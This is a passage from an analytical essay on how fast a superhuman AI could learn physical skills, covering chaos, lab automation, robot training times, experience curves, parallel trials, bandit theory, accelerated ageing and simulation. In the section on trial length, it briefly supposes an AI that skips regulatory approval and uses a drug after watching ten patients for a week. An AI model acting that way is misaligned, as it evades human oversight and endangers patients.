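
When the data are equally probable under A and B, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. In the invented chemical plant, the spare pump fed a longer pipe than the other pump did. The world's chemistry books would be the same if it had fed a shorter one, so an AI could study them for a thousand subjective years without finding out which was true, but it could find out by measuring the pipe once.

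Reed's objection, that better efficiency can't help a learner with no relevant data, is strongest here. It is much weaker for the TEA laser, because the relevant physics was in the textbooks. Even where the data are missing, efficiency matters again once the learner makes its first observation. The objection shows that an AI would have to observe some things for itself, but not that it would need many observations.

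Chaos sets a different kind of limit, because it prevents long forecasts even when there is plenty of data. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error starts at *e* and doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it has grown to

*e* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than the historical average for the place and season. If errors doubled every day, for example, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about ten days. A superintelligence would face the same limit, because its data wouldn't include the tiny differences that decide the outcome.

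Yudkowsky's physicists had an easy subject because a falling apple isn't chaotic. But people also get good results from chaotic systems without predicting them in detail. The designers of the TEA laser didn't need to know where an arc would form, because they used a pulse too short for one to form. A good pinball player likewise tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it. A machine that measures as it works can correct small errors before they grow.

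If people can reliably repeat something, its success can't depend on details that nobody can predict or control. Chaos is therefore a reason to doubt a plan to calculate everything in advance and then act once, but only a weak reason to doubt that a machine could learn a craft people already practise.

### Engineers against algorithms

Researchers have directly compared learners with and without prior knowledge in chip-making. To etch fine holes in a silicon wafer, an engineer has to choose a combination of settings for a machine that uses plasma, an electrically charged gas. Each test costs money, so data are scarce. For a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes such machines, turned the problem into a game. Engineers and algorithms tuned the same simulated process, and whoever reached the target at the lowest cost won.

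The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation. After each test, such a program estimates how the result depends on the settings and how uncertain that estimate is, then picks the next test with the highest expected gain. Engineers tended to change one or two settings at a time, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *When And Where To Implement AI/ML In Fabs*, while the algorithms changed several together.

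The engineers did better in the early stages, and the algorithms were far cheaper near the target, where the tolerances were tight. The cheapest approach was to have a highly expert engineer start and an algorithm finish. Kanarik and colleagues report that this halved the cost compared with using engineers alone, in the abstract quoted by Semiconductor Engineering's *Virtual Process Game To Benchmark Performance of Humans And Computers*. The timing of the handover seems to have mattered. Slides by Lam Research give a success rate of 42 per cent for one handover point and, elsewhere, 99 per cent for the collaboration.

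This pattern fits the theory. The engineers' knowledge ruled out most of the possible settings before the first test, and the algorithms were better at using the last few results. A superhuman learner would presumably combine both abilities, so the experiment gives some support to the short-delay view. But the measured saving was a factor of two, and the whole contest was simulated. APS's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development* concedes that the simulation was not "precisely predictive". That weakness affects the costs more than the ranking, because everyone faced the same simulated process. The algorithms also lacked the general knowledge of physics that today's large models have, so a factor of two is not an upper limit on the saving.

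### Hours of practice on real robots

Robots that learn on real hardware have needed little practice for some skills. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues put a four-legged robot on its back and let it learn by reinforcement, without a ready-made simulator. The robot built a model of how its body responded and practised in it between real movements. It learned to roll over, stand up and walk in one hour. When the researchers then began pushing it, it adapted within ten minutes.

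Fitting parts together tolerates much less error than walking does. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the HIL-SERL system on tasks such as assembling parts of a computer and fitting a timing belt. A person demonstrated each task, then corrected the robot while it practised. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded almost every time, and their average success rate was about twice that of robots trained only to imitate people. The human corrections are a large part of the method, so we can't tell from these training times how long a robot would take to discover the same skills alone.

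More recent systems begin with a large model that has already learned from many other tasks. The company Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that its model π*0.6 had improved at folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso through practice. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In 2026 the company described a lighter method, *RL Token*, for refining precise steps such as driving a screw or plugging in a cable. After a few minutes to a few hours of practice, robots did the hardest part of a task up to three times as fast. In April 2026 another company, Generalist, claimed that its model GEN-1 had an average success rate of 99 per cent on a set of tasks, using about one hour of robot data for each.

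The developers measured all these results themselves, on tasks they had chosen. The reported hours also leave out the experience used to train the starting model, which for GEN-1 was more than half a million hours of recorded physical work. In the theory's terms, that earlier experience gave the models a better starting weight. Reed can point out that the early data came from real activity, as he said it would have to. His opponents can answer that a company has to collect such data only once, and that each later skill then takes an hour or so.

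None of these robots is a superhuman learner in every domain, and folding laundry is easier to practise than separating rare earths. A robot can retry plugging in a cable within seconds. The results are therefore good evidence that somatic skill need not take years to acquire, at least where attempts are short and success is easy to recognise. They are weaker evidence about skills where the outcome of an attempt is slow to appear or ambiguous.

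Confirming that a skill is reliable takes more trials than learning it does alone. If a robot succeeds 100 times out of 100, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 per cent. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, we would need about 3,000 successes in a row. A cleverer learner might need fewer if it measured how close each attempt came to failing. But if it can observe only success or failure, and has no other grounds for confidence, thinking faster doesn't reduce the number of trials it needs. An AI that needed to succeed only once could skip these extra trials.

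### A steeper curve or a single gain

Once production starts, every unit made is a further chance to learn. Costs in many industries fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. Economists call this an experience curve, or Wright's law:

cost of unit *n* = cost of the first unit × *n*^(−*b*)

The cost halves after every 1/*b* doublings, so a larger *b* means faster learning. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) collects estimates of 1/*b* to forecast how fast robots could build more robots. It is about three doublings for the whole economy and ranges from one to ten for chemical industries.

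All these estimates come from human-run industries. In the comments on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, argued that a superintelligence should need fewer doublings because it would learn more from each experiment. Tom Davidson replied that this would produce only a one-time gain. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from every unit, making one would be like making ten, and costs would then fall along the same curve as before.

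The two models' results are similar at first and then diverge. In the illustration below, costs halve every three doublings for the human factory and every two on the "steeper curve".

| Cost to reach, compared with the first human-made unit | Units needed: human factory | Units needed: one-time tenfold gain | Units needed: steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 512 | About 51 | 64 |
| One sixty-fourth | 262,144 | About 26,000 | 4,096 |

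Kokotajlo asked whether ten-year-olds running a robot factory would only need to build ten times as many robots to match Tesla's price. Davidson thought the children would probably get stuck, and that people might likewise get stuck at a level a superintelligence could pass. But he objected to giving the superintelligence a permanently steeper learning curve, because its advantage per unit would then keep growing, perhaps from ten to over 1,000, and he saw no reason why it should.

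Kokotajlo answered that the advantage does grow like this when one side gets stuck and the other doesn't. He added that modern engineers could build a working rope bridge on the first try, where an ancient culture might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson accepted that the scientific method had made people far more efficient at learning, and that a superintelligence might discover something comparable. In that case the advantage could reach 10,000 to one, either all at once or gradually enough to look like a steeper curve.

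They ended up closer to agreement than they had started, but neither had data on how intelligence affects the slope. Kokotajlo made a testable prediction that different car companies would have different slopes. Even if he is right, it would be hard to attribute the difference to better thinking, because car companies also differ in their equipment, suppliers and investment. The dispute matters a great deal for production at scale, but hardly at all for an AI trying to build one working device, because it would make too few units for the curves to separate.

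## Running many trials at once and waiting for slow ones

Forty trials can take three weeks or more than two years, depending on how many of them have to wait for an earlier result. In the industrial process with 40 on-off switches, each trial takes three weeks. If each switch has its own measurable effect, a plant with 40 test rigs can check all the switches at once. But if a wrong setting at one stage ruins the material before it reaches the next, nobody can check the second switch until the first is right, so 39 of the rigs stand idle.

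Dependent rounds are trials that must follow one another because the learner needs each result to design the next. One round may contain thousands of trials, but a project with *R* dependent rounds and a cycle time of *c* can't take less than

*R* × *c*

If each round of trials takes 60 days and depends on the results of the previous one, twenty rounds take 1,200 days, or more than three years, however many copies of an AI think in between. Fifty machines could run a thousand trials in those rounds, and adding another 950 machines would not make them finish sooner. If the thousand trials were independent of one another, 1,000 machines would finish them in 60 days.

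### What extra machines can speed up

Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, made a similar argument about computers. He estimated that about 40 per cent of the instructions a computer carried out were data housekeeping, which appeared to be sequential, so several processors could not share it. Programmers might halve that share at best. He concluded that this work alone would limit a computer with extra processors to five to seven times its original speed.

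His paper has no equations, but the formula now called Amdahl's law expresses the argument. If a share *p* of the work can be divided among *N* machines and the rest cannot, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

With *p* = 0.95, ten machines give a speed-up of 6.9, a hundred give 16.8 and a thousand give 19.6. No number of machines gives more than 20. Suppose a project consists of five weeks spent building an instrument and 95 weeks of independent tests. A thousand machines would finish the tests in less than a day, but the project would still take just over five weeks.

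Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people usually use a bigger computer to run a bigger problem, with finer detail, rather than to run the same problem faster. Nearly all the extra work can run in parallel. By Amdahl's formula, 1,024 processors would reach a speed-up of only 91 if one per cent of the work were sequential. Gustafson reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on three engineering problems, compared with the time one processor would have needed for the enlarged versions.

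Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A plant breeder with a thousand times as many plots can compare a thousand times as many varieties this year, but the harvest won't come any sooner. Extra machines therefore help more when an AI wants to learn many skills at once than when it is waiting to learn a single skill.

### Preparing for every answer

A learner with plenty of equipment can avoid some waiting by starting the next trials before it has the last result. Suppose each trial gives a yes or a no, and the learner can work out in advance what it would try after either. It can then run three trials together: the first one, the follow-up to a yes and the follow-up to a no. It wastes one follow-up, but it completes two rounds in the time of one. At that rate, the project of 20 rounds at 60 days each would take 600 days instead of 1,200.

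| Rounds covered at once | Trials in total | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,200 days |
| 2 | 30 | 600 days |
| 4 | 75 | 300 days |
| 10 | 2,046 | 120 days |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 60 days |

The first few doublings of speed require relatively few extra trials, which favors the short-delay view. A fourfold gain takes fewer than four times as many trials. But a tenfold gain takes about a hundred times as many, and a twentyfold gain more than 50,000 times as many. The number of trials rises faster still if each has more than two possible outcomes. With ten outcomes, covering three rounds at once takes 111 trials. A learner that was good at predicting results could prepare only for the likely ones, so better thinking would save time here.

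Trials can't run at the same time when one needs something that another makes. An engineer can't test the second layer of a chip on a wafer that has no first layer, and a chemist can't test a follow-up reaction on a compound that nobody has made yet.

AIs that worked only on software would also have to wait. Genewein and colleagues point out that digital researchers working at superhuman speed would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) discuss two such obstacles. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and training a new system can take months. They think better algorithms could keep shortening both the experiments and the training. This solution depends on the learner's own discoveries making its trials quicker, and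 a better training algorithm doesn't speed up a physical process such as cement hardening.

### How few rounds can be enough

A result from statistics on the "bandit problem", named after slot machines, gives the short-delay view stronger support. A gambler has *T* plays and faces several machines with different unknown average payouts. The gambler's regret is the expected gap between what the best machine would have paid over all *T* plays and what the chosen machines paid. In the batched version, the gambler has to choose all the plays in a round before it starts and sees the results only when it ends.

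*Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies the choice between two options, with clinical trials in mind. Doctors treat patients in groups, and the data from one group influence the design of the next. In each round before the last, the method gives both treatments to equal numbers of patients. If one treatment is clearly better at the end of a round, all later patients get it. If neither is clearly ahead when the last round begins, the patients in that round get the one with the better average.

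Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to any number of options, *K*. With *M* rounds, they showed that the regret in the worst case grows roughly as

√*K* × *T*^(1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*)))

At best, a fully sequential learner achieves about √(*K* × *T*). The table shows this for a million trials, counting only the part that depends on *T* and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

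| Rounds | Approximate size of worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 (one trial at a time) | 1,000 |

Four or five rounds do almost as well as a million rounds. The number of rounds needed grows as log log *T*, where *T* is the number of trials, so squaring the number of trials adds only about one round. In the four-round plan, the learner would look at its results after roughly 1,600, 63,000 and 398,000 trials. At 60 days a round, the plan would take 240 days if the learner had enough equipment for the largest round.

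A few rounds are enough because the harm from using a worse option depends on how much worse it is. If one option is much worse, the learner can detect this in a small first round, before wasting many trials. If two options are nearly equal, the learner needs an enormous round to tell them apart, but using the worse one in the meantime does little harm per trial. Gao and colleagues also showed that choosing the size of each round based on earlier results brings essentially no further gain.

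A stricter standard is to match a sequential learner even when the best option is clearly ahead, where sequential learning does especially well. This takes more rounds, on the order of log *T* for *T* trials. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a simple algorithm that comes within a constant factor of the sequential optimum with a number of rounds proportional to log *T*. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so almost all of a million trials can still run side by side.

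These theorems assume that the learner has a complete list of options at the start and can try any of them at any time, that the results are independent, and that the odds don't change. Those assumptions fit a search for the best of 50 known catalysts. They fit the TEA laser badly, because nobody trying different electrode shapes had "build a metal frame to shorten the lead" on the list. If a trial needs a tool the learner hasn't built yet, the first round can't include it, however many trials run in parallel. Results from identical machines may also be less independent than the theorems require, since the machines can share a fault.

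Regret also grows with √*K*, where *K* is the number of options. This is harmless for 50 catalysts, but the process with 40 switches has about 1.1 trillion combinations, too many for a learner to try each even once. It would need to learn something about how the switches affect one another, which might take several dependent rounds.

### What sets the length of a trial

Once the number of rounds is as low as it can go, the remaining delay depends on cycle time, which is how long each round takes. Dario Amodei's list of limits also includes the speed of the outside world. Some official cycle times come from physics or biology, and others come only from rules and habit. A new kind of learner could escape the limits set by rules and habit much more easily.

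The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, said in 2021 that a wafer takes about 12 weeks to get through a chip plant, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. The American Concrete Institute's building code normally specifies the strength of concrete at 28 days. The OECD's Test Guideline 451 normally requires studies of whether a chemical causes cancer in rodents to last 24 months. The US Food and Drug Administration says a phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before a drug's approval, lasts one to four years.

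| Trial | Usual time | What sets the time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wafer through a chip plant | 12 to 20 weeks | Physics, because the layers must follow one another, and queues for machines | Letting urgent wafers skip the queues; testing single layers separately |
| Concrete strength test | 28 days | Mostly habit, written into building codes | Predicting the result from early strength or from a heated sample |
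| A field season of spring wheat | About four months, usually once a year | Biology and climate | Long artificial days indoors; a second site with a different season |
| Rodent cancer study | About two years | Biology, because tumours take time, and regulation | Six-month studies in genetically altered mice; arguing from other evidence |
| Phase 3 drug trial | One to four years | The pace of the disease, recruitment and regulation | More patients; early signs that predict the final outcome |

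Testing cement at 28 days is a convention, since cement continues to harden for months. Builders often test samples after seven days and estimate the later strength from the results. A learner with a good model of cement could probably stop many tests even earlier. Wheat takes months to ripen for biological reasons, but breeders can still avoid much of the wait for a new variety. Watson and colleagues reported in *Speed breeding is a powerful tool to accelerate crop research and breeding* (2018) that long artificial days gave up to six generations of spring wheat a year, compared with two or three in an ordinary glasshouse. That helps a breeder combine traits, but the breeder still has to grow the variety through a season to find out how it yields in a field.

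Running more trials at once can sometimes shorten a single slow one. Many drug trials wait for a certain number of events, such as infections or heart attacks, and the waiting time is roughly

events needed / (participants × events per participant per year)

If a trial needs 150 events and one participant in a hundred has one each year, it would take ten years with 1,500 participants and one year with 15,000. The Pfizer-BioNTech trial of a Covid-19 vaccine enrolled about 44,000 people during a pandemic and had its 170 cases within four months of starting. But adding participants speeds up a trial only when the events can happen early, so even a larger trial could not have shown within four months how well the vaccine protected people after five years.

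A learner that filled a chip plant with parallel experiments could make every one of them slower, because they would queue for the same machines. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a job waits on average *u*/(1 − *u*) times as long as the machine takes to process it, where *u* is the share of time that the machine is busy. At half capacity the wait equals the processing time, and at 90 per cent it is nine times as long. To avoid this, the learner would need spare machines, which are extremely expensive in a chip plant.

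An AI that didn't want anyone's approval could skip the waits that come only from regulation. For example, it could use a drug after watching ten patients for a week. That might be enough for a crude purpose, but the AI would learn nothing about rare or late side effects.

### Ageing things faster

Engineers often can't wait ten years to see whether a part will last ten years, so they heat it. Many chemical reactions speed up with temperature according to the Arrhenius relation. A process runs faster at the test temperature than in normal use by a factor of

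exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*_use − 1/*T*_test)]

Here *E* is the activation energy, roughly the energy molecules need to react, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and the temperatures are in kelvin. An electronic part that normally runs at 55°C and ages by a process with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts will age about 78 times as fast at 125°C. A test of 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at that temperature therefore ages the part as much as nearly nine years of normal use.

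The answer depends heavily on *E*. If the true value is 0.5, the factor is only 22, and the same test simulates about two and a half years. A learner can estimate *E* by running tests at several temperatures in parallel, but the estimate holds only if the same process causes the failure at every temperature. A hen's egg develops into a chick in three weeks at about 38°C, but heating it to 100°C does not produce a chick sooner.

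Heat can also hide a problem, because it speeds up processes with a low activation energy much less than others. A process with an *E* of 0.2 electronvolts would run only about 3.5 times as fast in the test above, so 1,000 hours would cover less than five months of it. So a part could pass the test and then fail in its first year. Some parts also wear out from bending, damp or dust, which heat alone doesn't reproduce. Partly for such reasons, international guidelines for new medicines specify six months of data from accelerated storage and normally at least twelve months from ordinary storage conditions.

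A superhuman learner might avoid some of these errors by examining the heated parts closely and recognising damage that wouldn't occur in use. It would still have less evidence about slow processes it had never observed. It could ignore those processes if it only needed one device to work for a week.

### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories show how many rounds a machine needs and how long they take. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays. In 17 days the laboratory tried 355 recipes and, by its developers' count, made 41 of 58 target compounds.

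Programs trained on published syntheses supplied the recipes for 35 of the 41 compounds, so most of that success did not depend on learning from one round to the next. For the other six, the first recipes had produced none of the target, and the system used the failed attempts to find a better one.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable. Many of the supposed new compounds were probably known materials in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. The robots had made and measured hundreds of powders in 17 days, but the system could not reliably identify them, so running more trials at once would only have produced more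 mistaken results.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks chose a task with a much clearer measure of success. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 design mixtures for making a protein without living cells. The mixtures contain DNA, the machinery from broken-up bacteria, and many salts and nutrients. The protein glows, so a machine can measure how much each mixture produced. GPT-5 designed plates holding up to 78 mixtures, with four copies of each, and Ginkgo's robots ran them. The project took six rounds over six months.

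| Round | Plates | Mixtures tested | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated some ingredients so that the robots could dispense them accurately |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Began buying extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Afterwards, switched to a different DNA design and improved the bacterial extract |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Gave GPT-5 web access, data tools, fuller results and a paper on the previous record |
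| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Kept a similar approach |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Adopted a new way of scoring the designs |

Smith and colleagues report 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in total, but their figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives higher totals of more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates. The best mixture made a gram of protein for $422, compared with $698 for the previous record, and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre. According to OpenAI, once GPT-5 had the tools and papers, it set the new record within three rounds and two months.

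People deserve some of the credit. In the first round, copies of the same mixture on one plate varied by more than 40 per cent. GPT-5 pointed this out, but Ginkgo's staff tested the ingredients by hand and fixed the problem. Smith and colleagues attribute the fourth round's large improvement to the new tools and data and to the better DNA and extract, so we can't tell how much GPT-5's designs contributed. The comparison with the record also uses the other laboratory's published figures instead of a side-by-side test. OpenAI concedes that the work covered one protein in one system, and that laboratory work "still involves practical details that need experienced operators". A lasting barrier would consist of tacit knowledge of those details.

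Each reaction was meant to run for 20 hours, so the six rounds would have needed five days of incubation if all the plates in a round had run at once. The project took six months. Running plates in turn, preparing ingredients and improving the process must have taken some of the remaining time. Smith and colleagues mention that incubations could also run longer than planned when the laboratory was busy. A faster learner with more robots and better-prepared supplies could probably have cut the six months a great deal. But each round depended on the one before, so six rounds would still have taken at least five days unless the learner changed the reaction or measured it earlier.

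Other groups have automated similar work with more specialised programs. In *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis*, Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues (2025) built an automated system for the same type of reaction. Its program picks mixtures that are both informative and different from one another. ChatGPT-4 wrote all the code for the design stage, and nobody had to revise it by hand. *Optimized Machine Learning for Autonomous Enzymatic Reaction Intensification in a Self‐Driving Lab* describes a laboratory that tuned five conditions of enzyme reactions at once. Its developers first compared search programs on simulated experiments, and the best one then needed few real experiments. The best conditions agreed with published work, which is a good check on the method but also means that people had already largely solved the task.

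Parallel searches can also show whether a result depends on luck. In *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape*, Rapp, Bremer and Romero (2024) gave four AI agents the same goal of finding heat-tolerant enzymes. The agents searched in different ways but all quickly found such enzymes, which makes it less likely that any one of them was just lucky.

All these tasks suit a machine because the options are easy to list, a trial is short and an instrument gives the score. *High-throughput yeast engineering in biofoundries*, a 2026 review, calls the successes of early autonomous platforms narrow and names engineering whole cells as the next step. Hou and colleagues note that robotic arms for jobs such as moving small volumes of liquid are still expensive and inflexible, so people in most academic laboratories do this work by hand. To run thousands of trials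 at once, an AI would first have to buy, borrow or build the machines, and building them could take further rounds of trials, each depending on the one before.

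## Simulation as a substitute for physical trials

A learner with few or slow machines can practise on a computer model of them instead. A simulated trial uses up no materials and can run faster than the real process, alongside thousands of others. Simulation could therefore reduce the number of physical rounds and the wait for each result, which makes it central to the short-delay view. Reed's fourth premise is that simulation can't supply the missing practice. For physical skills, much depends on the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a learner moves a skill from simulation to real equipment.

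### From the model to the machine

The aim is usually a controller, a program that turns sensor readings into commands. Engineers go through roughly these steps:

1. They write a model of the equipment from its drawings and the known physics.
2. They give the real machine and the model the same commands, and adjust the model until both respond alike.
3. They train the controller in the model, usually by reinforcement learning.
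4. During training, they vary the quantities they are unsure of, such as friction, at random from one attempt to the next.
5. They test the controller on the real machine.
6. They record where the machine departed from the model, correct the model and train again.

Steps 2, 5 and 6 need the real machine, so simulation reduces the number of physical trials without removing them.

Step 4 is called domain randomization. Suppose a robot has to lift a part, and nobody has measured how slippery it is. If the model always uses the same friction, the robot learns to grip just hard enough for that value, and drops the real part if it is slightly more slippery. If the friction varies, the robot learns a grip that works across the whole range, which with luck includes the true value.

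This has a price. Let *R*(*π*, *λ*) be the score of a controller *π* when the uncertain quantities have the values *λ*. Random variation favours the controller with the best average score over the range. If the true values are *λ**, then

*R*(*π*_average, *λ**) ≤ max over *π* of *R*(*π*, *λ**)

The left side can equal the right but never exceed it. In the example, the robot grips harder than the real part requires, and perhaps moves more slowly. A wider range is more likely to include the true conditions, but it usually makes the controller more cautious. A controller with a memory can recover some of the lost performance by inferring from its first few movements which conditions it is in.

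### A hand, a drone and a fusion machine

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a robot hand by randomly varying the simulated conditions on a very large scale. Existing software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the hand only had to learn how to turn them. The team fitted its model of the hand to measurements, and added tendons and pulleys to the model because the real finger joints moved visibly differently from the simulated ones. It thought no simulation could capture the cube accurately, so instead of fitting the cube, it used a program that widened the range of conditions whenever the controller did well and narrowed it when the controller did badly. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

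Training took several months and about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The team then gave the real hand ten trials with a cube that had sensors inside. The hand completed 15 face rotations in six trials and 26, the most that any scramble requires, in two. With only cameras to read the cube, it completed 15 rotations twice and never completed 26. Robots have learned other skills on real hardware in about an hour, so a dexterous hand may not need 13,000 years of practice. The team could use that much because simulated practice was easy to generate.

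The project also measured the drawbacks and benefits of random variation. A separate program estimated the cube's orientation from camera images, and the team trained it with and without random changes to the lighting, colours and camera positions.

| How the team trained the program | Error on simulated images | Error on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Without random variation | 4.0° | 128.8° |
| With random variation | 6.5° | 7.8° |

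The program trained without variation performed better in the simulation but was useless outside it. The controller also seems to have used its memory as intended. In simulated tests, turning the whole cube over took about 5.6 seconds the first time and about 4 seconds later. When the researchers wiped its memory halfway through, the controller slowed down and then sped up again.

Racing drones can't fly so cautiously. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) relied on measurement instead in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. Their drone, Swift, raced three human champions on a real track and won 15 of 25 races, taking five of nine against one, four of seven against another and six of nine against the third. It also set the fastest time by half a second. Its first round of training ran 100 million simulated steps in 50 minutes on one workstation.

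Swift then flew three real runs, about 50 seconds in all, while motion-capture cameras recorded its true position. The team used the recordings to correct the simulator. To predict the drone's acceleration in a given situation, the corrected simulator looked up the five most similar recorded moments and adjusted for the errors the original simulator had made in them. Nobody had to explain why the errors occurred. A second round of corrections changed the simulated lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round was practically enough.

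More real flying went into the simulator than those 50 seconds. Aerodynamic forces are hard to calculate from first principles, so the team had already fitted them to flight data from the same track. In simulated tests, a controller trained with random variation but without the real data could not finish a lap once the physics or the sensor readings became more realistic. Kaufmann and colleagues admit that this comparison was not entirely fair. The rival methods did better when given the same model of the sensor errors, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

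Swift was so specialised that it could fail if a change in the light altered how the track looked. The human pilots could recover from a crash, but Swift had not been trained to do so. In a commentary reported in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, Guido de Croon adds that it would also have to handle wind and less clearly marked gates.

The third case involves a much more expensive machine, a tokamak, which uses magnets to hold a hot plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber for fusion research. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for the 19 magnetic coils of the TCV, a Swiss tokamak. They ran 5,000 copies of a simulator in parallel, usually for one to three days, and the controller then worked on the real machine without further training. In a first test lasting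 about a second, the plasma's edge was typically within 0.75 centimetres of its target, and 2 centimetres would have been acceptable. Another controller held two separate plasmas in the chamber for a fifth of a second. The team thought older methods could probably have done this too, but only after a great deal of engineering.

People who knew the machine had made this possible. The team varied the plasma's pressure and resistance at random within ranges taken from past experiments. They knew which conditions the simulator got wrong, and penalised the controller for entering them. They also knew that the power supplies could get stuck at zero when a current changed direction, so they taught the controller to avoid currents near zero. An AI new to the TCV would have had to learn about the power supplies from the staff, their records, or a failed experiment.

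### Simulators that learn from recordings

In all three cases people wrote most of the simulator by hand. Since then, many robotics researchers have turned to world models, which are neural networks that predict what will happen next from what the robot sees and what it is about to do. A world model learns from recordings of real robots, so it can pick up how drawers stick from videos of robots opening them, without anyone having to write an equation for it. Such a simulator can therefore contain know-how that nobody has put into words.

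Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of simulator in *World-Gymnast*. They took a robot-arm controller that had learned by imitation and let it practise either in a conventional simulator, which included copies of the test stations, or in a world model. A public testing service then ran the resulting controllers on real robots, with 50 trials for each task.

| Task | Imitation only | After practice in the conventional simulator | After practice in the world model |
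|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put a toy eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The world model did better on three of the four tasks, although Sharma and colleagues had not trained it on these tasks. Realism may not fully explain the difference, because the rewards also differed. In the conventional simulator the robot rarely completed a task at first, so the researchers gave it partial credit for each step. In the world model they rewarded only complete success. Even 78 per cent is far below what a factory would accept.

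Practice in a world model can also fail to improve a robot's performance, or make it worse. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), practice in an existing world model led to no improvement or a decline on two of four real tasks. Practice in a model that followed the robot's commands more faithfully improved performance on all four, and the final success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher. Each rate comes from 25 trials, so a difference of 12 points is only three trials. *WoVR* (2026) reports that an earlier method gained 13.4 points on one robot arm but only 3.4 on another with noisier movements. It attributes the difference to hallucination, in which the world model simulated events that would not have happened in reality.

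Adding real trials to simulated practice helps. *WorldSample* (2026) combines real practice with a world model. It averaged 82 per cent success over five tasks, compared with 56 per cent for HIL-SERL, a method in which a person corrects the robot as it practises. It reached 95 per cent with half as many real steps on inserting parts and a third fewer on sorting. Success on the hardest task rose from 10 to only 42 per cent, and the general world model predicted poorly until the researchers adapted it to their robot. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), practice with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent. These are developers' own figures for short table-top tasks, but several groups have now obtained real gains.

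World models can also replace some physical testing. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) found that success rates predicted by a video model were strongly correlated with those on real robots. The researchers also found unsafe behaviour in the simulator and reproduced it on the hardware. This could save an AI many of the trials it needs to confirm that a skill is reliable. But to show that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, the simulator would have to predict rare failures accurately, and these appear least often in the recordings it learns from.

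### A digital twin of a plant

Engineers also simulate whole plants. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular machine or plant, kept up to date with its sensor data. It predicts what each sensor will read next. If its predictions are persistently wrong, engineers can infer that the twin is missing something, even if they don't yet know what.

In the invented chemical plant, a twin built from the drawings would have the right length for every pipe if the drawings were correct, but one built from operating records might not. The technician always waited twenty minutes before sampling from the spare pump, so the records would contain no stale samples. A twin could reproduce every record without including the longer pipe, and it would then wrongly predict that her successor could sample without waiting.

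The better a plant's staff are at avoiding trouble, the less their records show about what causes it. World models for robots have the same weakness. *VLAW* (2026) reports that they tend to be over-optimistic because successful demonstrations dominate their training data, and corrects this by adding recordings of real attempts, including failures. An AI in a chemical plant could collect similar data by deliberately taking a few samples too early. It would need permission to do so, and some mistakes in a plant are much more expensive than a spoiled sample.

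### Where simulations go wrong

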